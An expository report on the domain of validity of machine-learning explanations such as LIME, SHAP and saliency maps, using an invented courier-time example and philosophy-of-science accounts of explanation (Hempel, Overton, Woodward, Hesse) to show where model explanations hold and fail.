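# Communicating the domain of validity of machine learning model explanations

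## What is a domain of validity, and what has one?

A domain of validity is the set of conditions under which a model, law or explanation is accurate to a stated tolerance. Newtonian physics, the usual example, is accurate enough for most everyday engineering, but not for work that needs high precision at very large or very small scales. The precision needed depends on the task. Engineers can ignore general relativity when they build a bridge, but a satellite navigation system that ignored it would give positions too inaccurate to use.

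Machine learning also produces models, and over the last decade researchers have developed many methods for explaining their outputs. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compared these explanations to Newtonian physics. They pointed out that most are simplified copies of a complicated model, accurate over a restricted range and potentially misleading beyond it. Anyone who relies on such an explanation has to know where that range ends, but Mittelstadt and his colleagues thought researchers generally avoided finding out. The model being explained also has limits, so a user can be within the explanation's limits but outside the model's, or the reverse.

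### Trained models and their errors

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers collect training data, which consists of examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs come close to those answers. A model for delivery times might calculate a number of minutes from the distance, the hour and the weather. People want explanations because the rule connecting these inputs to the output is implicit in the adjusted numbers, not written down by anyone, and a large network has millions of these numbers or far more.

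Developers test a model by holding back some examples during training and running the finished model on them. The model's average error on these examples is the test error. Because it is an average, a model with a low test error can still make large errors on some kinds of input. The held-out examples also come from the same source as the training data, so they can share its quirks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the held-out messages right, partly by relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out messages shared this pattern, so the test error did not show that the classifier would do worse on messages from elsewhere.

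An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) instead applies the term to data outside the model's intended target domain. A firm might train a model on city trips and then sell it for use across the whole country. A rural trip would then be unlike the training data but within the intended use, so it would be out-of-distribution only under the first definition. Such inputs are a problem because nobody has a reason to withhold them from the model. From here on, this report uses the first definition.

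### Kinds of explanation

The methods that follow are all post-hoc: they take a finished model and compute an explanation for it afterwards.

LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in the same paper, is the best-known local surrogate. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model that approximates those outputs near the original input. The simple model is usually a short weighted sum, and its weights serve as the explanation.

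*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the difference between a given output and the model's average output among the input features. If the average delivery estimate is 35 minutes and this one is 30, SHAP might assign −8 minutes to the short distance and +3 to the rain. These shares are Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to split the proceeds of a joint effort.

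Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse heat map of the regions that raise the score for a chosen class, such as "dog". The map is 14 by 14 cells in two common networks of the time. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), scores each pixel. It moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. The pixel scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the actual image.

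A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different output. For example, if the parcel had been ready at two o'clock instead of five, the estimate would have been 22 minutes. Software searches for a small change that produces the wanted output. The model itself computes the new output, so there is no approximation, as Mittelstadt and colleagues observe. However, the explanation covers only that one altered case.

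Concept-based methods explain a model's output using ideas that people have words for, instead of pixels or single features. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), for example, a user supplies pictures of striped things, and the method estimates how strongly the network's internal representation of stripes pushes its output towards "zebra".

LIME, SHAP and the two saliency methods are feature attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for its influence. The numbers depend on choices built into the method, such as which baseline to compare with or what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method in this family relies on assumptions. They cite an experiment in which Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between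 explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Two domains, two tolerances

A compact notation comes from Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Slightly simplified, it has three letters. The phenomenon is f, the true relation between inputs and outcomes. The model is h, which training selects to approximate f. The explanation is g, which some method E computes from the model, so that g = E(h). The explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the phenomenon. No third link joins g to f directly, and Oh and Jin argue that even two flawless links would not show that the phenomenon works the way the explanation describes. (The papers on LIME and SHAP use f for the model, which is a trap for anyone reading them side by side.)

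The model and the explanation each have a domain of validity, but the phenomenon does not, because it does not represent anything and so cannot be wrong.

The domain of competence of a model h contains every input x for which |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ τ, where f(x) is the true value and τ is the largest error that the user can accept. The domain of an explanation g contains every x for which |g(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest acceptable gap between explanation and model. If the outputs are labels instead of numbers, the two labels must match. Defining either domain for numerical outputs requires choosing a tolerance, and the right τ depends on the use. For example, a customer deciding whether to stay at home can accept a larger error than a restaurant that has to deliver meals hot.

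The second definition assumes that an explanation gives an output for inputs other than the one it explains. A weighted sum does this when someone puts new values into it. Lundberg and Lee generalized this by treating any explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right. A heat map fits this view less well. It describes one image and gives no output for other images until someone decides how to apply it to them, so its domain is more often undefined than small.

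Published definitions also differ in how much they demand:

- Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box, centred on the explained input, in which the match between explanation and model stays above a threshold at every point. No finite number of queries can establish that for an arbitrary model, so they settle for high probability.
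- *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores an explanation by its root-mean-square error against the model within a set radius. A good average can hide a pocket where the two diverge.
- Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, accept an explanation on a region if it is simple enough and its error there is within ε of the lowest error that any candidate of the same type achieves. Read literally, this lets a poor explanation through whenever all its rivals are poor too.

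The definition above is closest to the first of these, with a fixed tolerance that has to hold at each input.

A developer needs only the model to map the domain of an explanation, and can query it as often as the budget allows on inputs that have never occurred. Mapping the domain of competence requires facts about the world, which somebody has to collect. The experiments of Fossemò and colleagues illustrate this difference. The researchers used neural networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer, and fitted logical rules to imitate the networks. They fitted the rules to the networks' predictions rather than the people's own answers, so where a network misjudged someone's taste, a faithful set of rules would misjudge it in the same way.

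On inputs in both domains, the explanation differs from the phenomenon by at most τ + ε, because at worst the two errors add up. This bound may not hold for inputs outside one or both domains.

### An invented example

Suppose a courier firm trains a model on past trips of 1 to 20 km, with distance as the only input. The firm accepts errors of up to 5 minutes from the model (τ = 5) and a gap of up to 2 minutes between explanation and model (ε = 2). All the figures are made up.

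A model estimates that an 8 km trip will take 30 minutes. A dispatcher asks for an explanation and gets "each extra kilometre adds 3 minutes", or g(x) = 30 + 3(x − 8). This formula stays within 2 minutes of the model's estimates for trips of 5 to 11 km. Three queries then come in, for trips of 8, 18 and 60 km, and the dispatcher also requests a new explanation for the 60 km trip.

| Trip | Actual time (f) | Model's estimate (h) | Explanation in use | Time it implies (g) |
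|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 31 min | 30 min | made at 8 km | 30 min |
| 18 km | 48 min | 50 min | made at 8 km | 60 min |
| 60 km | 100 min | 35 min | made at 8 km | 186 min |
| 60 km | 100 min | 35 min | made at 60 km | 35 min |

At 8 km, both the model and the explanation work well. At 18 km, the model is still good because it accounts for longer trips using faster roads, but the explanation no longer matches it, implying 60 minutes where the model gives 50. This doesn't affect a dispatcher who only reads the estimate, but it misleads one who uses "3 minutes per kilometre" to work out the estimate in their head or to judge whether 50 minutes is suspiciously low. This is easy to fix by computing a new explanation at 18 km.

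The same remedy fails at 60 km. The training data contained no trips close to that length, and the model returns 35 minutes, roughly the average of the trips it was trained on. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that real networks' predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. The invented model's prediction is constant around 60 km, so the fresh explanation is that extra distance makes no difference. This explanation matches the model perfectly, but the model's estimate is still 65 minutes too short.

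A dispatcher might suspect a problem here, but only from already knowing that longer deliveries take longer. If the model had kept adding 2 minutes per kilometre beyond 18 km instead of going flat, it would have predicted 134 minutes for the 60 km trip, which is 34 too many. The new explanation would then have been "each extra kilometre adds 2 minutes", which looks just as sensible as the explanation at 8 km.

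The training range, 1 to 20 km, is only evidence about the domain of competence. The model may do fine at 22 km, and it may do badly at 19 km if only a handful of past trips were that long. A delivery can also fall outside the training data for reasons other than distance. If the firm collected its trips in summer, an 8 km delivery in a snowstorm is out of distribution even though 8 km is within both ranges.

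Something close to the 60 km case has happened with chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, whose work Oh and Jin recount, trained networks to detect COVID-19. The networks predicted well on held-out images but lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. Saliency maps faithfully showed which regions drove the predictions, including the markers that distinguish left from right on the film. The maps showed these markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs, so telling them apart required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

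Readers can ask where an explanation can be trusted as a description of the model, and querying the model can largely answer that. They can also ask whether the explanation gives any indication of where the model itself can be trusted. A perfect match between explanation and model, like the one at 60 km, doesn't help answer this second question.

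## Which parts of a scientific explanation does a model explanation have?

In the courier example, the dispatcher's explanation at 60 km matched the model perfectly but was wrong about deliveries. A scientific explanation has to be right about the world, and philosophers of science have listed the other parts it needs. With their lists, we can check which parts a heat map or a LIME sum has.

### Deduction from laws

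*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) started the modern debate about scientific explanation with the example of a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges the thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the mercury warms too, and its level rises because it expands much more than glass.

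Some of the statements in this account describe particular facts, which Hempel and Oppenheim call antecedent conditions. The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is in hot water. Other statements are general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise. The sentence that describes this behaviour is the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it are the explanans:

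> C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (antecedent conditions)
> L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
> Therefore: E (explanandum)

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account, from the Greek word for law. It sets four conditions:

- The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
- The explanans must contain general laws, and the deduction must need them.
- The explanans must have empirical content, so that an observation or experiment could in principle test it.
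- Every sentence in the explanans must be true.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring an explanation to have strong supporting evidence rather than to be true, but decided against it. Suppose a theory is well supported today but not next year. Under the weaker requirement, an explanation based on that theory would be correct now and incorrect next year. They thought it more natural to say that the explanation had never been correct, although people once had good reason to believe it.

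They also held that an explanation and a prediction have the same structure. The same argument explains the mercury's movement if it has already happened and predicts it if it hasn't. Many everyday explanations leave out too much to serve as predictions. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" contains no laws and too few conditions for anyone to have predicted the accident. Sometimes the missing parts are too obvious to mention, as when we say a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it into hot tea.

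The 1948 paper set aside laws that hold only in a certain percentage of cases. Hempel later covered these with the inductive-statistical account, in which at least one law states a probability, such as "a thing of type Q has property P with probability r". The explanans then supports the explanandum to degree r instead of guaranteeing it, and Hempel required r to be very high. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a woman who has breast cancer and a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which makes the disease more likely. This wouldn't be enough by Hempel's standard, because a raised probability can still be well short of very high.

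Neither account is widely accepted today. Suppose someone puts a hex on some salt and drops it into water. "All hexed salt dissolves in water" is true, since all salt does, so we can validly deduce that the hexed salt will dissolve even though the hex had no effect. Counterexamples like this have convinced most philosophers that an explanation needs something more than deduction from laws, such as causes. But the deductive-nomological account is still a useful checklist, and much of the debate about neural networks still uses its terms.

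### Theory, model, kind, entity and data

A finer list of parts comes from Overton (2012), in *Explanation in Science*, who started from what scientists write. He collected 781 articles from one year of the journal *Science*, drew random samples of sentences, and worked out in each case what was explaining what. He needed five categories. For the thermometer, they could be filled like this:

- *Data* are measurements, such as a series of readings of the mercury's height.
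- An *entity* is a particular thing in space and time, such as this thermometer.
- A *kind* is a class of things, such as mercury or glass.
- A *model* is a simplified picture of how kinds behave, such as a tube and a liquid column that warm up one after the other.
- A *theory* is the general framework behind the model, which here is the physics of heat.

A member of any of the five categories can explain a member of any other category, or another member of its own, so there are 25 possible forms of explanation. Depending on the form, the connection between the thing that explains and the thing explained can be causation, modelling or argument.

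*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) applies these five categories to neural networks. The mapping is informative, although it treats the categories as the structure of a deductive-nomological explanation. Overton meant them somewhat differently, as part of a new general account that covers causal explanations as well as deductive ones.

Holmberg and his colleagues find that a network fills only three of the five places. The images are data. The labels usually name kinds, such as "zebra" and "horse", but they refer to entities if developers train the network to tell individual zebras apart, perhaps by a scar. The network has no theory, and so no model of the kind that a theory justifies. Holmberg and his colleagues put the trained network where a physicist would put a law, and they describe it as a statistical regularity that training extracted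 from examples.

Erasmus and his colleagues discuss a classifier that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer.

| Part | Thermometer in hot water | Mammogram labelled "dense" |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | The mercury drops, then rises | The network outputs "dense" for this image |
| Antecedent conditions | A glass tube, mercury, hot water | The image's pixel values |
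| Law | Thermal expansion of mercury and glass | None (the trained network takes its place) |
| Theory | Physics of heat | None |
| Scientific model | Tube and column warming in turn | None |
| Kinds | Mercury, glass | Fatty, scattered, heterogeneous, dense |
| Entity | This thermometer | This patient's breast |
| Data | Readings of the mercury's height | Pixel values and radiologists' labels |
| Link to the explanandum | Deduction | Calculation with the network's weights |

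A post-hoc explanation has even fewer parts than the right-hand column lists. A heat map of the mammogram marks the pixels that mattered most, which are some of the antecedent conditions, but omits whatever connects them to the output. A LIME sum includes a connecting rule, but the rule only roughly approximates the network near one input.

The important gap is in the row for the law. The law of expansion applies to all mercury within a known range of conditions, including mercury in thermometers that nobody has built yet. The developers of the mammogram classifier fitted it to 41,479 images. They have no comparable reason to expect it to work on images from a different kind of scanner, and can find out only by testing it. *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* also concludes from the missing theory that a network can't identify the borders of its own domain without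 human help. A classifier with four density categories will put an X-ray of a foot into one of them, unless its developers have added something to catch such images.

The same paper also claims that a network contains no model that could be falsified, which is true only in a limited sense. Anyone with labelled images can show that a network's outputs are wrong, and developers do this whenever they measure test error. But such a test can't falsify an explanation of why dense tissue looks the way it does, because the network doesn't contain one.

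The word "model" has three meanings here, which causes some of the confusion in this area. To a physicist, a model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, usually based on a theory. In machine learning, it is a function with fitted parameters. A surrogate is a third kind of model, one that represents another model. *Towards Benchmarking* separates the first two meanings by writing "DN-model" and "ML-model". Oh and Jin call the relation between a surrogate and a network "model-of-model". They avoid the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term "model-model" because it suggests that the surrogate and the network are both candidate representations of the world.

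Holmberg and his colleagues tested their scheme on nine papers about linking a network's internals to human concepts. None of the nine used a theory to explain anything. Two extracted explicit rules from a network, and one of these produced logical rules about where the eyes, nose and mouth have to be for the network to recognise a face. The review classifies these rules under "model". This is consistent with the claim that networks leave that place empty once the three meanings are separated, because the rules are a model of the network's decisions, with no theory of faces behind them. Nine papers from one narrow search are enough to illustrate the scheme but not to establish how common each form of explanation is.

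### Can a network's output have a scientific explanation?

Erasmus and his colleagues think that all this worry about missing parts is a mistake. In their view, researchers who set out to invent explainable AI overlooked several perfectly good accounts of explanation that already applied. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every explanation has an explanandum, an explanans and some process that connects the two.
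2. Making the explanans more complex may make an explanation harder to follow, but it doesn't stop it from being an explanation.
3. A network's output fits this structure under each of four standard accounts.
4. So a network's output is explainable, however large the network is.

Hardly anyone disputes the general structure. The claim about complexity is also hard to fault for deductive explanations. If an output follows from a law L, and L follows from a hundred smaller laws, then the output follows from those smaller laws by a longer deduction.

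The disagreement is about the third step. For the deductive-nomological account, Erasmus and his colleagues propose an explanans that lists every weight in the mammogram classifier, the connections between its 18 layers, and the numbers that encode the image. They add the rule that the most probable category becomes the output, so the classification "dense" follows by arithmetic.

They use the inductive-statistical account for a different explanandum, the classifier's accuracy. The classifier agreed with radiologists on 77% of test images across the four categories, and on 90% after the hospital began using it. Details of the training procedure and the images are supposed to make such figures probable.

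The other two accounts are causal. Wesley Salmon held that we explain an event by showing how it was produced by causal processes and their interactions, such as two sound waves meeting and canceling each other out. The "new mechanists" explain a phenomenon by describing the parts and activities that regularly bring it about, as a textbook does for protein synthesis. Erasmus and his colleagues describe a network's nodes as the parts and the passing of signals as the activity.

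If Erasmus and his colleagues are right, people lack understanding rather than explanations. A list of millions of weights explains an output without helping anyone understand it. They use "interpretation" to mean turning such an explanation into a more understandable one.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the third step for all four accounts. His objections to the deductive version matter most, and some are stronger than others.

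The stronger objection to calling a list of weights a law is that the weights describe one particular network, and Hempel required that laws make no reference to particular things. The weights are more like the specification of a machine than like the law of thermal expansion, which holds for any sample of mercury. Hempel also ruled out "laws" that merely summarise a finite number of particular facts, and Páez thinks a description of a trained network does only that. But the network's function covers every possible image, and Páez himself remarks earlier in the chapter that networks resemble laws in having infinitely many inputs.

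Another objection is that no explanans can be known to be true. Páez argues that nobody can verify which weights are at work in the hidden layers, since many different settings would produce equally accurate networks. This objection seems weaker than Páez takes it to be. The training data may not single out one setting of the weights, but the training run ends with one, and the developer can read it from the saved file. The objection does hold for outsiders, such as a patient or a hospital that can only send images to a network and see its outputs, because they have no access to the weights.

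Páez's earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gave a different reason why the truth requirement is not met: deep networks are often stochastic. Chance does affect training, for example through the order of the examples, but once trained, a standard image classifier always gives the same output for the same image. Páez himself relies on this point in *Axe the X in XAI* to argue against the inductive-statistical version.

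Truth is a much bigger problem for the explanations people use. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model. A surrogate always differs from its model somewhere, so it is false as a description of the model. One solution, which Páez doesn't adopt, is to state the tolerance and the range. The rule "Each extra kilometre adds 3 minutes" is false of the courier firm's model, but it is true that "Between 5 and 11 km, this rule stays within 2 minutes of the model's estimate." A dispatcher can deduce from the second statement that the model's estimate for an 8 km trip lies between 28 and 32 minutes. An explanation with a stated domain can therefore meet the truth condition, but its explanandum is vaguer.

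Páez prefers to drop the condition. He argues that researchers should aim for understanding, which he measures by what people can do with a system, such as work out what would have happened with a different input. Simplified models help people do this in science even though they are strictly false. His position is reasonable, but it makes the limits of an explanation more important, because a false rule that is useful at 8 km gives bad answers at 18 km.

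On the remaining accounts, Páez is more convincing. He objects that a statistical law about a classifier's accuracy is only another way of saying that the classifier is reliable, and doesn't explain why it gave this output. He also objects that talk of signals between nodes is only an analogy with causation, because a network is a mathematical object. The chips that run the network do have causes and effects, but nobody knows how to usefully match these to the steps of the calculation.

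In *Dissecting Scientific Explanation in AI*, the philosopher of science Juan Durán makes the stricter demand that an explanation specify its explanans (what does the explaining), its explanandum (what is explained) and the relation between them. The weight-by-weight deduction could meet this demand, but a heat map could not, because the viewer has to supply the relation.

However, the weights entail the output "dense" whether or not the tissue is dense, and they would also entail an output for an X-ray of a foot. So an explanation that covers only why the network produced this output can meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions without showing whether the output is correct.

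### Everyday explanation

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter doubt that people who ask about a model's output want a scientific explanation. They follow Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed social science research on how people explain things to each other. Everyday explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They are selective, because the speaker picks one or two causes from many. They are also social, because the speaker fits the explanation to what the listener already knows. Ordinary language philosophers had earlier emphasised how one person uses an explanation to answer another's question, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*.

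*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) uses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" to show that a good answer depends on the contrast the asker has in mind. If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", a good answer is that there was pie too, but Adam is watching his diet. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant wants to know why the output was "no" instead of "yes". The applicant may only want to know which small changes would have led to a "yes", and counterfactual explanations provide that information.

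Miller went further, claiming that all explanations are contrastive, but Räz disagrees. Someone can ask for everything that led to an output without having an alternative in mind, and a complete answer is possible if the model is a weighted sum of a few inputs. Contrast narrows a question, which is useful mainly when the full answer would be too long.

Everyday explanations leave out laws and conditions, which is a problem when the listener can't supply them. "The sugar disappeared because I put it in hot tea" works because everyone knows from experience roughly when sugar dissolves and when it doesn't. The same listener has no such experience of a neural network. If a heat map highlights a dog's ears, the viewer may assume that the network would recognise any dog with similar ears, when it might fail on a dog in snow.

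Holmberg and his colleagues found this assumption throughout the nine papers they reviewed. The methods in those papers leave users to work out that an explanation reflects the training data and the network's design, and covers only part of reality. In one of the papers, a network trained only on stop signs on poles could treat the pole as necessary and miss a sign without one. A driver who saw the sign and the pole highlighted together would need to know about the training images to recognize the danger. Users may well want everyday explanations, but these depend on shared background knowledge, which doesn't include the limits of a network.

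### The model or the world?

Holmberg and his colleagues also noticed that the nine papers rarely made clear what their explanations were about. Some were about the network, and others seemed to be about the things in the images. One network in the review used objects to recognise scenes, and an explanation of its output could be "this is a bedroom and not a stable because it contains a person and a bed". This correctly describes how the network sorts images. Readers could easily take it as a statement about bedrooms too, which is risky because a stable can also contain a person and a bed.

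*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of explainable AI. Researchers want to explain the AI system in the narrow sense, while in the broad sense they may want to use the system to learn about the world. The same tool can serve both purposes. A developer might use LIME to find out why a network made a mistake, while a biologist might use it to look for features of cells that point to an unknown mechanism.

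Particle physics offers an example of the broad sense. Physicists wanted to know whether a network that separated interesting collisions from background noise had learned to use certain known physical quantities. Adding these quantities to the training data hardly improved the network, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the information about them from the data. The network had evidently been using that information, though the physicists learned nothing about how it did so. They could draw this conclusion because they knew beforehand which quantities mattered.

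Without such knowledge, it is much harder to justify drawing conclusions about the world from a model. Oh and Jin argue that even if a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, it doesn't follow that the explanation describes the phenomenon's structure, by which they mean its causes and mechanisms. Researchers test whether a model is reliable by comparing its outputs with outcomes, and whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the structure of the phenomenon, so neither can show that the model shares it.

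The problem with the chest X-ray networks that relied on left-right markers was easy to detect because their performance fell at new hospitals. Oh and Jin's next case is harder. Suppose staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones in every hospital available for testing. One network uses the lungs and another uses the patient's position. They make identical predictions on all the available images, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them. A faithful explanation would show which feature each network used, but not which feature had to do with the disease.

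A single patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy person could settle the question. We assume that no such patient turns up, so researchers have to create or find such a case. They could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the position, or look for a ward that positions everyone identically. Both approaches require knowledge about lungs or hospitals that the researchers did not get from the network.

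In the last case, the model predicts correctly for every possible input, but it may still work differently from the phenomenon. A quartz clock and a pendulum clock can show the same time all year, but someone who opened the quartz clock to learn how the pendulum clock works would get an accurate description of the wrong mechanism. Similarly, two models could agree with the phenomenon everywhere while only one shared its structure. A scientist who happened to have the model with the right structure would hold a true belief about the phenomenon, but only by luck, because with the other model the same evidence would have supported a false belief.

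One reply is to build the right structure into the model, for instance by forcing a network to estimate the state of the lungs before it makes a diagnosis. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model could describe part of the phenomenon correctly. But the designers supplied that part from what they already knew. The design doesn't specify how the network carries out each step, so the same problem arises at that finer level.

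This argument shows that reliability and faithfulness don't guarantee shared structure, but it leaves open that they provide evidence for it. If a scientist has good reason to think that only two mechanisms could produce a certain pattern, a model that rules one of them out is informative. Oh and Jin would correctly reply that the list of two mechanisms came from outside the model. An explanation of a model therefore needs independent evidence before it supports a claim about the world.

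They describe two ways of reading such an explanation. On the strong reading, it shows how the phenomenon actually works, which the argument rules out without further evidence. On the weak reading, it suggests how the phenomenon might work, giving scientists a hypothesis to investigate. Even the weak reading needs some theory or experiment for comparison. Otherwise, nobody can tell a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data, such as the markers on the X-ray films.

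Emily Sullivan is more optimistic about what people can learn from opaque models. As Boge and Mosig report, she argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than ignorance of the model's inner workings. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households on a grid move away if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even mild preferences can lead to strongly divided neighbourhoods. Someone can learn from this model without knowing how a programmer implemented it, but they need evidence about how people choose where to live.

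Sullivan agrees with Oh and Jin that a machine learning model doesn't have to resemble its target to be useful, and that what makes it informative comes largely from outside the model. They disagree about how much understanding this outside evidence can provide when the model itself is opaque. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, whose reply Boge and Mosig also discuss, think Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding, in which someone is familiar with a subject but can't say why things happen. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good test. Its link to evidence is excellent, since it was trained on about 170,000 known structures, and biologists now know far more about protein shapes because of it. But it doesn't provide a mechanism that explains why proteins fold as they do.

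Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show why a mechanism matters. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons were an effective remedy, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Some suppliers had boiled the juice or kept it in copper, and the navy had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Once chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, people could tell which juice would fail before a crew fell ill.

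## How do scientific explanations state where they hold, and do model explanations do the same?

Before chemists identified vitamin C, the navy had a remedy that worked under certain conditions, but nobody knew what those conditions were. When an explanation rests on an established theory, though, scientists can often calculate in advance where it will fail and by how much.

### The pendulum

A pendulum of length L takes roughly 2π√(L/g) to swing out and back, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula explains why long pendulums swing more slowly than short ones. For a pendulum one metre long, it gives a period of 2.006 seconds.

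The formula leaves out how far the pendulum swings, even though this affects the period. Gravity pulls the weight back towards the middle with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. The equation of motion has no simple solution with sin θ in it, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. At 5 degrees this hardly matters, because θ is 0.0873 and sin θ is 0.0872. At 90 degrees, θ is 1.57 but sin θ is only 1. The replacement makes the force too strong on wide swings, so the calculated period is too short.

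Physicists can also solve the equation with sin θ left in. If θ₀ is the widest angle the pendulum reaches, the answer is:

> True period = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

| Widest angle | Simple formula | True period | True period is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.006 s | 2.007 s | 0.05% |
| 20° | 2.006 s | 2.021 s | 0.8% |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.368 s | 18% |

Anyone who chooses a tolerance can use the fuller theory to calculate the simple formula's domain, without an experiment. A tolerance of 1% allows swings of up to about 23 degrees, and a tolerance of 0.1% allows about 7 degrees. A clockmaker needs a stricter tolerance still, because an error of 0.05% adds up to about 43 seconds a day.

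Newtonian physics has the same relationship to relativity. Newton's formula underestimates momentum by a fraction of about v²/2c², where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. The error is less than one part in a trillion for an airliner, and about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light. Relativity has limits too, as Mittelstadt and colleagues note, and physicists are still looking for a single theory accurate at every scale.

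Scientists can also find limits by measurement. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature as if its molecules never interacted. Experimenters had measured how real gases depart from the law at high pressure before Johannes van der Waals published a more accurate equation in 1873.

### Provisos and analogies

The series for the pendulum deals with only one limit. The simple formula also assumes that the string doesn't stretch, that air hardly slows the weight, and that no magnet pulls on it. Hempel called such assumptions provisos in a 1988 paper. To deduce anything about a real system from a theory, we have to assume that nothing else is interfering. We usually can't list everything that might interfere using the theory alone, because it lacks the terms. A theory of gravity, for example, has no terms for magnets or draughts.

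Even in physics, no explanation comes with a complete list of the conditions under which it holds, so it would be unfair to demand one from machine learning. Physicists state the limits they know about and rely on their training to notice the rest.

The philosopher Mary Hesse had a useful way of recording partial knowledge about where a model matches what it represents. Suppose we model gas molecules as billiard balls. Both move and collide, which is a positive analogy. Billiard balls are coloured and molecules aren't, which is a negative analogy. Properties we haven't yet checked are neutral analogies.

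Mittelstadt and colleagues apply Hesse's scheme to explanations of machine learning models and argue that users must know where an explanation is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. In the courier example, the rule "each extra kilometre adds 3 minutes" is a positive analogy between 5 and 11 km and a negative one at 18 km. At 14 km it is neutral until somebody queries the model there. A dispatcher who hears only the rule can't tell which distances fall into which category.

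### Invariance and depth

A pendulum formula that fails on wide swings hardly counts as a law by Hempel's standards. The philosopher James Woodward has a weaker requirement. He asks for a generalisation that relates changes in one variable to changes in another. It must be at least approximately right about the actual case, and about at least one case in which someone changes the first variable and gets a different outcome. The change must be an intervention, meaning that it leaves the other causes of the outcome alone. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies this account to machine learning.

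Cutting a pendulum's string to a quarter of its length halves the period, as the formula predicts. The formula can also be used to calculate the length from the period, but pushing the pendulum back and forth faster won't shorten its string, so the length explains the period and not the other way round. Buijsman points out that software can reverse the direction. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but if a program calculates heights from shadows, the shadow's length explains the program's output.

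Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it still holds when conditions change within some range. With a tolerance of 1%, the pendulum formula is invariant under changes in swing up to about 23 degrees. On this account, a limited range is normal, and the formula can still explain what happens within it.

Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward used the same idea to compare explanations, calling one deeper than another if it lets us answer more questions about what would have happened had things been different. The series for the pendulum is deeper than the simple formula because it also holds for wide swings. An explanation can gain depth by covering more cases or by being more accurate about the cases it already covers. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" may fit a particular patient, but if only the low-density kind is harmful, an explanation that names that kind is also correct for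 patients with high levels of the other kind.

### Approximate models without a range

Mittelstadt and colleagues compared model explanations to Newtonian physics because most explanations are approximate models, and how useful they are depends on the user. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can use it to predict what the original model will do or to find faults in the original. A lay person who takes the approximation as an account of how the original works can be misled.

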